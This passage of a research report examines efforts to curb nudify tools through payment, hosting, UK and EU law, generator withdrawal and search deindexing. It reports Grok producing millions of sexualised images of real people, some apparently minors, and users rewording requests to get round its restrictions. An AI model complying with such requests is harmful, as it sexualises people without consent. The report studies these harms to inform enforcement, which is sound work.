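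Affiliates make an advertising ban harder to enforce because the operator can leave the evasion to strangers, who act on their own initiative to earn commissions. The operator loses nothing when a platform suspends one of them. Patane found affiliates' material on coupon websites, on video platforms and in documents planted on the websites of universities and government agencies. Affiliates would have no reason to continue if they couldn't get paid, so payment companies are important to stopping the advertising as well as the sales.

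### Payment and hosting

Many nudify sites appear to take ordinary card payments. ISD found references to Square on 39 of the 181 sites it studied, to Stripe on 25 and to PayPal on 20, though some of these sites may not have actually used the services. When ISD examined 28 sites more closely, it found that card payments went through intermediaries that converted the money into cryptocurrency. Customers see a familiar checkout page, but the card company may be unable to tell what they bought.

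At least four of the 28 sites also accepted Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. Many nudify bots inside Telegram accept only Stars or similar in-app payments. Apple and Google therefore process purchases that can end up paying for images their own rules forbid. One site with more than a million monthly visitors took 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited individuals to collect payments through their personal accounts. Paying these intermediaries is probably expensive, so pressure on payment companies may have reduced the operator's profits even though it didn't stop the sales.

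Cutting off payment does not directly stop sites from offering free images. Mantzarlis found that in December 2026 six of ten leading sites produced a nude from a test photo without charging for it, and one image may be all that a teenager wants. But revenue from paying customers covers the computing costs of the free images. A sustained loss of that revenue could therefore end the free images too, though only after a delay, so a study of the first few weeks would miss the effect.

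Hosting is even more concentrated than payment. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to serve 62 of the 85 sites that Lakatos examined, and Google's sign-in service worked on 53 of them. In ISD's larger sample, about three-quarters of the sites depended on Cloudflare or Vercel, another hosting company, and one registrar had sold 36 percent of the domain names. Mantzarlis found leading sites still using Cloudflare and Google in December 2026. When ISD surveyed the sites, it saw no sign that the suppliers knew what these customers were doing, but researchers had by then been publishing such findings for some time.

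These figures can't show that infrastructure bans fail, because the largest suppliers have not yet withdrawn from the market together. The nearest precedent is the first police seizure of booters' web addresses, after which the booters lost most of their traffic, even when they soon reopened elsewhere. A nudify site might lose visitors in the same way, since many visitors go straight to its address. However, most of the 28 sites ISD studied closely had a Telegram channel, bot or affiliate group that they could use to announce a new address.

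Owners can also send customers to a site that is already running. Among the 28 sites, ISD found signs of at least 12 operators with several domains each. If one domain closes and its visitors move to another with the same owner, the displacement ratio may be close to 1 and the owner loses almost nothing, even though a list of closed domains would suggest progress. Lakatos reports that some nudifiers shut down after two years of lawsuits, regulation and enforcement by platforms, while the market as a whole adapted. Researchers can't tell how much of that adaptation was the same people trading under other names unless they know who owned the closed sites and their rivals.

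Lawsuits also require a defendant whom a court can reach. Four-fifths of the domains in ISD's survey hid their owners' identities. One of the most popular sites had companies registered in England and Belize, and chose Estonian law for its contracts. It used one company to collect the money and another to provide the service. The owner can abandon either company without giving up the software or the customers.

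### The law in Britain and the European Union

Britain has extended its law from sharing fake nudes to making them and supplying the tools. Creating a synthetic intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, became a crime on 6 February 2026. The Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April, makes it a crime to supply nudification tools and gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images once someone reports them.

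ISD found that 163 of its 181 sites were accessible from Britain on 1 April, four weeks before the Act passed. A later count could use this as a baseline. Since July 2025 British law has required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, but only two of the 163 did so. Another 61 asked visitors to click a button, and the other 100 did nothing.

It isn't clear that the Act made nudify apps disappear from ISD's searches between March and June. It passed in the middle of that period, but the app stores had also faced months of bad publicity. App stores don't yet have the main duties that Britain's Online Safety Act imposes on social networks and search engines, such as assessing the risk of illegal content. Announcing a ban can even help people find what it covers. Patane saw an X user reply to a British government post about the new law by asking Grok, X's chatbot, which websites the law would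 affect.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

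A company may not supply an AI system intended to produce such material. It also may not supply one that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that people can obtain without significant technical modification. The second test is aimed at general-purpose tools. A photo editor that can undress people is legal if its maker takes proper steps to prevent that, such as filtering the training data, refusing requests and checking the output. The maker must also respond when people find ways around the safeguards, but what counts as reasonable depends partly on whether it released the system as open source.

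The ban's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers face swaps. It doesn't treat an edit as manipulation if the edit neither exposes more of the intimate parts already in the picture nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. An app that puts a classmate's face on an existing nude photo arguably does neither. A regulator could reply that the app has generated a new nude of the classmate, which seems closer to the purpose of the law. Unless face swaps are exempt, most of the apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested would appear to need new safeguards in Europe.

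The ban does not cover partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A fake picture of a classmate in her underwear would count as synthetic NCII under ISD's definition, but the ban would not usually cover it. The law also prohibits using an AI system to make the banned material, but the AI Act's definition of a user excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photo would therefore normally fall under national criminal law instead.

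National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says people can also complain to the authorities or go to court. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. It made these requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates large platforms.

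Those requests may matter more at first than the threat of fines. A nudifier with hidden owners and no European office can ignore a penalty, at least until its suppliers refuse to deal with it, but Apple and Google can't. Craigslist, an established American company with much else to lose, removed its personal ads within days of Congress passing FOSTA-SESTA in 2018.

### The first audit of the EU ban

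On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis and his co-author, Benjamin Shultz, tried from Germany and Italy to open the ten most popular nudify websites, and could open nine. They also tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the woman in it without payment, including the six that showed a fully nude result.

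The sites' main concession to the law seems to be a box or warning that asks customers to confirm they have consent. This is unlikely to be enough, because the regulation requires consent from the person in the picture, and its preamble calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A box ticked by the customer doesn't show that the person pictured agreed. Shultz told WIRED that the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026).

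Mantzarlis and Shultz recognise that their test has a legal weakness. The woman in the picture doesn't exist, so undressing her doesn't produce the material that the law forbids. In principle, a site could refuse photographs of real people and accept synthetic ones. That is unlikely for sites that advertise undressing anyone in an uploaded photo, but a regulator may need better proof to impose a fine. They suggest giving regulators full access to how the sites process images, or creating a legal way to test the sites with photographs donated by real people.

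An audit on the first day can show whether operators left before they had to. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, more than four months before the ban took effect. Nine of the ten were still open to Europeans on the first day, so the threat of the law had not driven most of them out of Europe. The tenth may have withdrawn because of the ban or been unavailable for another reason.

The audit can't show whether enforcement works, because none had happened yet. Belgium, Austria and Croatia had not appointed an enforcement authority, according to a Brussels Times report cited by WIRED. Only two of the ten sites were registered in the EU or had another connection to it, so they are the ones to watch first. If they close while the other eight continue, the ban will have affected only operators that European courts can easily reach, and their customers will be able to switch to the remaining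 sites.

The audit may be most useful as a baseline. The ten sites received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. Because the ban applies only in some countries, researchers can compare later changes in European traffic with changes elsewhere. They could not do this for MrDeepFakes because it closed everywhere at once. They could also use this method to measure any rise in European visits to smaller nudify sites, but not a move to disguised apps or downloaded models.

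Europeans who use a VPN to get around a block would appear to be visiting from another country, making the fall in European traffic look larger than it was. If Cloudflare or Google responded to European pressure by dropping these sites altogether, traffic would also fall in the comparison countries, making the ban look less effective than it was.

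## When an AI provider restricts or withdraws its generator

Most nudify sites run on models that others built, so closing a site leaves its generator in circulation. A generator's owner can restrict or withdraw the software itself, but the effect depends on where the software runs. DeepNude, which its makers withdrew in June 2019, ran on customers' computers. Grok runs on its owner's servers, so the owner could restrict it in January 2026 without needing access to users' computers.

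### DeepNude

On 23 June 2019 a website began offering DeepNude, a Windows and Linux program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Vice wrote about it, and within 24 hours the backlash led the makers to take it down. They said they would release no other versions and give nobody else the technology, according to MIT Technology Review's *A deepfake bot is being used to “undress” underage girls* (2020).

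The program had been available for five days. In that time its site had more than 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads, according to *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020), a report for Sensity, a company that tracks deepfakes. The makers could stop new downloads from their own site but could not recall copies already downloaded. Other people reverse-engineered the program and posted improved versions on code repositories and torrent sites. On 19 July, three weeks after promising that nobody else would get the technology, the makers sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

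A successor, a bot that undressed women in photographs, had already opened on Telegram on 11 July, 13 days after the withdrawal and eight days before the sale. Ajder and colleagues think it probably used an open-source copy of DeepNude. The dates support this, since the bot opened too early to have started with the licence that the makers later sold.

The bot was also easier to use than the original DeepNude, which needed a computer with a graphics processor to run efficiently. The bot ran on its own servers and worked on a phone. It was free, and users paid only to skip the queue and remove the watermark.

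By the end of July 2020, the two most active channels connected with the bot had publicly shared 104,852 of its images. Ajder and colleagues use that figure as an estimate of the number of women targeted. The number of women in the channels would be lower if some appeared more than once, but the total number of victims was probably higher, because nobody could count the images that users kept to themselves or sent privately. The membership figures are less certain, because the report gives 101,080 members in its summary and 103,585 in its main text, and many people probably belonged to several of the seven channels. The largest channel had 45,615 members.

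In a poll on that channel, 70 percent of respondents said they were mainly interested in private individuals and 16 percent in celebrities. Respondents were self-selected, but the images in the channels largely matched the results. This complicates the claim that fake nudes have recently shifted from celebrities to ordinary people. In 2019, where a tool needed only one photograph and had no rule about fame, most users were already choosing women they knew or had found on social media.

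These figures can't be used to calculate a displacement ratio, because nobody knows how many images DeepNude's customers made or how many of those customers later used the bot. The withdrawal may not have caused the bot to appear, because somebody could have built it from one of the 95,000 downloads while DeepNude was still on sale. The withdrawal did briefly limit the technology to people with some skill. Giorgio Patrini of Sensity told The Verge that the code was freely available but that using it required programming knowledge. In less than two weeks, one person with that knowledge had made the technology usable by people without it.

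### Grok's public account

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. Grok has a public account there, and anyone could reply to a woman's photograph by asking Grok to put her in a bikini. The edited image appeared in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) compare Grok with the older way of making a fake nude. The abuser had to find a tool, upload a photograph of the target, generate the image in private and post it somewhere. Each step took some effort and gave him a chance to lose interest. Grok combined these steps in one public reply.

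X added image editing to Grok in December 2025, and requests to undress people increased during the month. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok's account posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January.

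Several groups tried to estimate how many of these images were sexual. The New York Times used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41 percent of the images were sexualised images of women, or at least 1.8 million in nine days.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and counted men and children as well as women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classified 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, and from this estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok had made were sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to more than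 23,000. An estimate from 101 cases is fairly uncertain, but even a large error would leave many thousands.

Another widely quoted count came from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who analysed the account's output over 24 hours in early January. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) puts her count at about 6,700 suggestive or nudified images an hour. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* gives the same number for the whole 24 hours. The hourly figure must be right, because 6,700 a day would be about a thirtieth of the New York Times estimate. According to TechSpot, Oh also calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualised.

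A fourth sample, from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), contained 20,000 Grok images from late December, mostly before the peak. Fifty-three percent showed people in minimal attire.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share of images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Suggestive or nudified images | 85% | 6,700 |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 8,300 |
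| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 65% | 11,400 |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | No estimate |

The shares differ partly because the sources used different definitions. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the New York Times left out men and described its estimate as conservative. If Oh's hourly figure and percentage describe the same day, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, less than half the average of more than 20,000 implied by the New York Times total. She may have missed some images or picked a quieter day.

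None of the four estimates measures consent. Indicator noticed that a sizable part of the visible feed came from adult performers asking Grok to undress their own pictures so they could profit from the attention. Fontana and colleagues later collected requests that looked abusive, and only 4 percent of these were worded as if the requester was the person in the picture. If the January requests were similar, excluding consensual ones would reduce the totals only slightly, though people seeking publicity may have been more common when the trend was at its peak.

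Most of these images were also milder than what a nudify site sells. Comparing this collection with MrDeepFakes by size exaggerates the difference in harm, because a picture of a stranger in a bikini is milder than a pornographic video. But images on MrDeepFakes were seldom posted directly under the victim's own photograph.

### What changed on X

X limited the Grok account's image generation and editing to paying subscribers on 8 January, according to The New York Times, or 9 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the account from editing real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also promised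 further blocks in countries where such images are illegal.

The change on X was quick. AI Forensics sampled the account again on 13 and 14 January and found that fewer than 10 percent of images showed people in minimal attire, down from 53 percent. Verified users, who mostly pay for the status, made 22 percent of the images before the first restriction and virtually all of them afterwards.

If subscribers went on making as many images as before, the paywall removed 78 percent of the account's output. The share of images showing minimal attire also fell by more than four-fifths, so the number of such images would have fallen to roughly 4 percent of its earlier level. The true figure could be higher, because some free users presumably subscribed, but it's hard to find assumptions under which the number did not fall steeply.

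It is less clear how much of that fall X caused. The second sample dates from before the block of 14 January or from the day X announced it, so either X had started filtering earlier or something else also contributed. Indicator had predicted around 9 January that the requests would die out as people tired of the trend. The trend may have faded that quickly on its own, and no similar chatbot on a similar platform was left unrestricted to serve as a comparison.

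Some of the abuse continued. Fontana and colleagues sampled the account's public conversations from 19 February to 27 March. An AI model screened 50,041 conversations in which Grok had produced an image, and a human annotator reviewed everything the model flagged. In 1,526 of the 50,041, or 3.05 percent, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. Another 1,436 conversations contained images no longer available, perhaps because X had deleted them. Even if all of these were abusive, the share would be under 6 percent.

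The figures of 53, 10 and 3 percent should not be read as one falling series, because the studies counted different things. AI Forensics counted every image of a person in little clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted only images that a user had explicitly requested and that sexualised a real person. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the abuse had increased or decreased.

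The 1,526 confirmed cases in their sample came from 839 users who were still doing this. Most appeared only once, but nine accounted for a fifth of all cases. Since X now limited image generation to subscribers, it presumably had payment details for nearly everyone involved. Suspending those nine accounts could have removed their share of the cases, at least until their owners subscribed again under other names.

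Users had also adapted their requests. Conger and colleagues found that in late January the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced other revealing outfits. By February and March, only 5 percent of the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed involved a change into swimwear, while 54 percent involved a change into any sexualised outfit, including bikinis. This looks like displacement within a single product, from the request X had blocked to requests it had not, but nobody has a comparable breakdown from early January to confirm it.

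Restricting the generator also left old images online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. For some of the posts X had removed, the link to the image itself still worked.

### The same model next door

X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own website and app. Reuters tested the chatbot, rather than the public account, with photographs of nine of its reporters, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results. The reporters did not ask for full nudity. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, many of which stated that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. On 27 and 28 January it did so for 29 of 43. The share of prompts that produced such images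 fell from 82 to 67 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, ran its own test on 16 January. It reports in *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* that bikini edits still worked in the United States, both in the standalone app and within the X app. NCOSE doesn't specify whether it used the private chat inside X. If it didn't, the X app result conflicts with X's announcement.

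Grok's standalone product could also produce more explicit content than its public account had. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with the product and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who appeared to be minors. These conversations may not be typical of how people use Grok, but they show that the model would produce such content.

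Anyone who lost access on X therefore had a free and more permissive replacement from the same company. It is unclear how many people used it. Downloads of the Grok app peaked at more than 20 million in January and fell to about 8.3 million in April, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Social Media Today. The January figure covers both the craze and the weeks after the paywall, so it could include people who moved from X. The later decline is weak evidence against a lasting migration, because people who had already installed the app did not need to download it again, and most downloads probably had nothing to do with sexual images.

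The difference between the restrictions on X and those on the app matches the limits of the law. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January but left out xAI, because the Online Safety Act limits Ofcom's power over images that standalone chatbots create (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). AI Forensics notes that the EU's Digital Services Act likewise covers X but not Grok's own website. A company that wants to satisfy these regulators at the lowest cost will restrict only the product they can regulate.

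Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools when it had not enforced its existing rules. X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, although she argues that it was part of X's service or closely connected with it. The European Commission's investigation was still unfinished in December 2026. Judging by the public account, her criticism is fair. But better enforcement against X would not have closed the standalone app, whereas the AI Act's new ban applies to a generator wherever people use it.

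In June 2026 WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and xAI removed the links WIRED had uncovered (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). In July a British MP, Jess Asato, asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, 2026). The main advantage of a hosted generator is that its owner can still fix it after release, and such an order would test that advantage. It would also make it harder for the owner to loosen the safeguards later.

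### Whether the demand went anywhere

None of these studies followed users from X to other tools, so the displacement ratio for Grok is unknown. X is part of the reason, because it refused Fontana and colleagues' request for data. In Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch describes a similar refusal when it wanted to study accounts that promote nudify tools. Such accounts were common on X, so people who lost Grok's public editing could easily have found an alternative.

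The mainstream alternatives ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the prompts that Reuters tried, although Indicator cites WIRED's reporting that people had also got such images from Google's and OpenAI's chatbots.

Activity on the 4chan request board puts a limit on how much Grok use could have moved there. Cui and colleagues began collecting the board's posts on 27 January, about two weeks after X's second restriction. They found links to Grok there, and about 3,700 more posts a week than in 2025. Even if the whole increase came from people who had moved from Grok, it would equal only about a quarter of one percent of the 1.4 million sexualised images of women that Grok had been posting each week. One post doesn't necessarily correspond to one image, but no reasonable conversion would make the two figures comparable.

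Nudify sites could have absorbed far more displaced use without a noticeable change in their published traffic. The ten largest had about 1.8 million visits a day that winter, and the published total combines December, January and February. If users had made a tenth of Grok's sexualised images of women on those sites instead, at one visit per image, traffic would have risen by about 1 percent.

A better argument against large-scale displacement is that most of the demand probably arose on X itself. Grok posted at least 1.5 million more sexual images in the nine days after Musk's bikini picture than in the nine days before, even if every image in the earlier period was sexual. Some of the people who requested them may have come from nudify sites, but most probably didn't. In AI Forensics' sample, 95 percent of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to somebody else. People were joining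 in a public joke or trying to humiliate a woman in front of her followers, and a private image from a nudify site serves neither purpose until somebody posts it. Once X restricted Grok, they would have had to find another tool, upload a photograph and post the result themselves, and many had probably never wanted a fake nude enough to do that.

Other users were exchanging advice on Telegram about making explicit fakes with Grok. One complained that the craze under women's posts would "destroy grok fakes" and belonged in private groups. Users like him would be the most likely to move to another tool, but they had little reason to do so in January because the restrictions applied to the public account and they could still use the app. We can therefore learn a good deal from the episode about removing easy access from a mass platform, but very little about what committed users do when a provider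 shuts them out completely.

### Propaganda, fraud and other fakes

Providers also suspend individual accounts, including those they catch producing propaganda or helping fraudsters. Because the provider hosts the generator, a suspension cuts off the account at once, but the provider can't tell from its records whether the same person then opened an account with a competitor or downloaded a model.

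Competing generators are easy to find. In one week of January 2026, Indicator noted a viral fake image about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, whose creator said he had used Google's image generator, and a viral video of a fictional British MP, made with OpenAI's Sora. If either company had banned the person responsible, that person could still have used the other company's product.

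To measure displacement, a researcher would have to monitor the places where an operation publishes its fakes and check whether it publishes fewer after a provider bans its accounts. This is feasible for propaganda on social networks if the researcher can link posts from before and after the ban to the same operation. Grok was unusually easy to study because it posted its images publicly under its own name.

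## Removing abuse sites from search results

Search engines have several ways to make fake nudes, and the tools that produce them, harder to find.

A woman who finds a fake of herself on a gallery site can ask the search engine to remove that page or image from its results. The engine can then find and remove duplicates of the image, and filter explicit results out of similar searches about her. If many people get pages removed from the same site, the engine can demote or deindex the whole site. It can also show a warning when a query suggests that the user wants abusive material, even if no victim has complained.

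Most of these measures suit galleries better than nudify tools. A nudify site makes images privately for its customers and may publish none of them, so victims may have no page to report. A search engine that waits for removal requests before demoting a site therefore tends to miss these tools.

### Google's changes in 2024

Google extended several of these measures to fake images in July 2024. After a successful removal request, its systems also look for duplicates and try to filter results for similar searches. Google also demotes sites with many removals. Higham (2024), writing for Google in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, reported that the year's ranking changes had reduced exposure to explicit image results by more than 70 percent on searches specifically for fakes of a named person.

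The 70 percent figure describes the drop in explicit images shown to searchers. If 1,000 such searches used to show 5,000 explicit images in total, they would now show fewer than 1,500. All the images would still be online, and searchers could look for them with another engine. Higham doesn't give the number of searches or explain how Google measured exposure.

The figure also leaves out people who come across a fake by accident. An employer or classmate who searches only for a woman's name and finds one may do her more harm than a stranger who was looking for it. Google's method of replacing fakes with news articles works better for celebrities, because there may be no articles about a private individual.

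There is some evidence that the changes reduced visits. American search traffic to the two leading deepfake pornography sites fell sharply between April and May 2024, according to Similarweb data cited in The Star's *Google works to reduce non-consensual deepfake porn in search* (2024). The data don't show how many people went directly to the sites instead.

If MrDeepFakes was one of the two sites, as its size suggests, its total audience may have shrunk as well. If nearly all of its views up to November 2023 came after it became popular in 2021, it averaged about 10 million views a week in that period, then roughly 6.5 million a week from November 2023 until it closed. But the totals are rounded, and Google's changes are only one possible cause of a decline.

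In September 2025 Google announced that it would also use digital fingerprints from StopNCII, a British charity's service for adults, to find and remove intimate images from its results. Microsoft had begun using them in Bing a year earlier. Hunt (2025), in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search*, wrote that survivors had asked Google to reduce the burden on them. Fingerprints reduce it because victims no longer have to find and report every copy, but victims still need the original image to create a fingerprint. Fingerprinting also doesn't address searches for nudify tools.

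Google later let victims who report an explicit image opt to filter out similar results. PPC Land's *Google just made removing your explicit images from search way easier* credits the 70 percent reduction to filters triggered by removal requests, but Higham attributed it to changes in ranking. Unlike those filters, a ranking change can protect someone who doesn't know that a fake of her exists.

### What searches still return

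A year after Google's changes, nudify tools were still easy to find. For an earlier ISD study, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, Puglielli and Craanen (2025) searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for three common terms for such tools, using a new browser account in Britain. Every search returned at least one route to a tool within the first 20 results. On Bing, a tool came first for all three terms, and for one term every result led to a tool. Google and Yahoo each listed a tool first for at least one term.

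404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* noted that these were unpaid results. In 2024, 404 Media had also seen Google showing ads for such apps in its search results. Google's *Policy update* (2024) banned Shopping ads, from May of that year, for services that make sexual deepfakes. By the winter of 2025–26, paid search brought the ten leading nudify sites only 1,406 of their 161 million visits, according to ISD. Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell how much the ban contributed to that low number, but removing the remaining search ads would clearly have almost no effect on the sites' traffic.

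In its 2026 study, ISD again found nudify tools on the first page of results from all three engines. Many of the top results were articles recommending tools or Telegram bots. Most appeared in niche publications about technology or pornography, but one was on a website about crochet. Writers often update these articles when Telegram removes a bot, so a search engine that deindexed only the tools would still show users current lists of replacements.

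ISD also asked six chatbots for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. They included Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, but both companies' search engines returned results for the same request. This suggests that identifying such requests is not the main obstacle to keeping these apps out of search results.

The two audits can't show whether search results improved between 2025 and 2026, because ISD used different search terms. The law has also changed since the first audit. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, noted in November 2025 that nudify tools were still legal to use in Britain. Repeating the same searches now would show whether the new British and European laws have made a difference.

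After the British MP Maria Miller called for a ban on one nudify app in August 2021, Google searches for it and similar products rose, according to Puglielli and Craanen. The app later closed, but an identical replacement was working in 2025. Other operators advertise new tools under the names of old ones, including DeepNude. If search engines demoted all results for those names, fewer people who heard about a banned app would find its successor.

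### How many visits depend on search

ISD's traffic figures give a rough estimate of how much deindexing could reduce visits to nudify sites. Over three months, the top ten received 40.3 million visits from unpaid search results and 84.5 million direct visits. If every search engine dropped all ten sites and nobody found another way to reach them, the sites would at first lose all their unpaid search visits, or 25 percent of their total traffic.

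The loss would be smaller if some searchers still reached the sites. Some presumably search for a site's name because it is quicker than typing the address, and they could type the address instead. If only one search engine removed the sites, other searchers could use a different one. If half of the searchers still reached the sites, the loss would be about 20 million visits, or 13 percent.

The eventual loss would also include visits from people who now go directly to a site but first found it through search. Search accounted for 53 percent of the visits that were not direct. If the same share of direct visits came from people who first found the sites through search, then search was responsible for another 44.5 million visits. The total loss would approach 85 million visits as these people lost interest and no new searchers replaced them.

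| Assumption | Visits lost over three months | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| At first, no searchers get through | 40.3 million | 25% |
| At first, half of searchers get through | 20.2 million | 13% |
| Eventually, no searchers get through | 84.8 million | 53% |
| Eventually, half of searchers get through | 42.4 million | 26% |

The assumption about direct visitors is a guess, with limited support from Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). The few young people in its survey who admitted making deepfake nudes said they found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. The table may also understate the role of search, because a person who searches, opens an article about nudify tools and follows a link from there counts as a referral. Referrals brought another 26 million visits, though many came from affiliates or other sources unrelated to search.

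Losses for these ten sites would not necessarily reduce the use of nudify tools by the same amount. ISD found 171 other sites, and if a search engine removed only the top ten, some of the others would take their places in the results, where people could click on them instead. Danaher and Hersh found that something similar happened when British internet providers blocked a single piracy site. Search engines would probably achieve more by demoting every nudify tool in the results for a given query, including new ones.

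Researchers could use the same kind of traffic data to measure part of the displacement after a search ban. If a site's monthly search visits were 10 million lower than they would have been without the ban, and its direct visits 4 million higher, the displacement ratio within that site would be 0.4. They would also have to check for displacement to other nudify sites and to search engines that had not acted.

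### An experiment with pirated films

The best evidence on how easily searchers give up comes from film piracy. People who want pirated films both search for them and see more links to them, so ordinary search records can't separate the effect of ranking from that of intent. To separate the two, Sivan, Smith and Telang built their own search engine for *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* (2019) and randomly assigned its users to different results.

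In the first experiment, 196 Americans chose a film, received a $20 prepaid card and used the engine to find a copy online. They could keep the film and any money left over. One group saw ordinary results, and 80 percent of them got the film legally. A second group saw legal sources at the top of every page and pirate links only on later pages, and 94 percent got it legally. In a third group, which saw pirate links promoted, 57 percent did.

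A second experiment with 234 college-age people found a larger effect. Demoting pirate links raised the legal share from 62 to 92 percent. Changing only the top three results on the first page raised it to 76 percent, but that increase could be due to chance.

The participants most like someone looking for a nudify tool are those whose first query showed that they wanted a pirated copy. Across the two experiments, 21 of the 25 who saw ordinary results pirated the film, compared with 6 of the 31 who saw results with pirate links strongly demoted. In the first experiment, those who saw demoted links kept searching, averaging about four searches compared with two and a half for the others.

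Demotion therefore cut piracy in this group by about three-quarters. If people searching for nudify tools reacted the same way, deindexing the top ten sites would at first reduce visits to those sites by about 31 million over three months, or 19 percent.

That is probably too optimistic, because the pirates could get the same film legally, whereas a fake nude has no legal substitute. Sivan and colleagues included only people who reported where they had obtained a film, and the dropout rate was similar in every group. The experiment therefore shows people switching to a legal copy rather than giving up. The prepaid card made switching easier, although a further experiment that gave participants only $1.50 had consistent results.

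The effect may also be larger for nudify tools, because a teenager who has just heard about them may not know any by name, whereas many people already know where to find pirated films. It's unclear from the experiment which difference matters more. The experiment also covered only one task, so it doesn't show whether people would learn to avoid the altered results over time. As with the study of Britain's 2014 piracy block, the film industry helped fund the research programme.

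### Warnings

A warning may persuade someone to stop searching without hiding any results. In *Think Twice Before You Search*, Nagaraj Rao and Thakur examine how to design warnings for people searching for non-consensual intimate images, real or synthetic, and describe the role of search as under-studied. The large field studies of warnings concern searches for CSAM.

Google has shown a warning on searches for child sexual abuse material since 2013. In February 2025 it replaced a message that mainly explained how to report illegal material with one that describes the consequences of looking for it and links to confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that received the new message with five that had no warning before or after the change. Three of the researchers work at Google.

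Among people who searched for CSAM, the new message reduced the share who searched for it again in the same session by 3.8 percentage points, plus or minus about 1.2 points. In European countries alone, the reduction was 5.6 points. Both reductions are relative to the old warning, so the effect compared with no warning could be larger.

Users clicked on one of the links to help in only 0.73 percent of sessions with the new message. Umbach and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not measure displacement. Google's records look the same whether a person gives up after reading the warning or opens a dark-web browser.

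In an earlier study of Pornhub, 82 percent of people who saw a warning didn't search for abuse material again in that session. Some of them would have searched only once anyway, so the warning deterred fewer than 82 percent.

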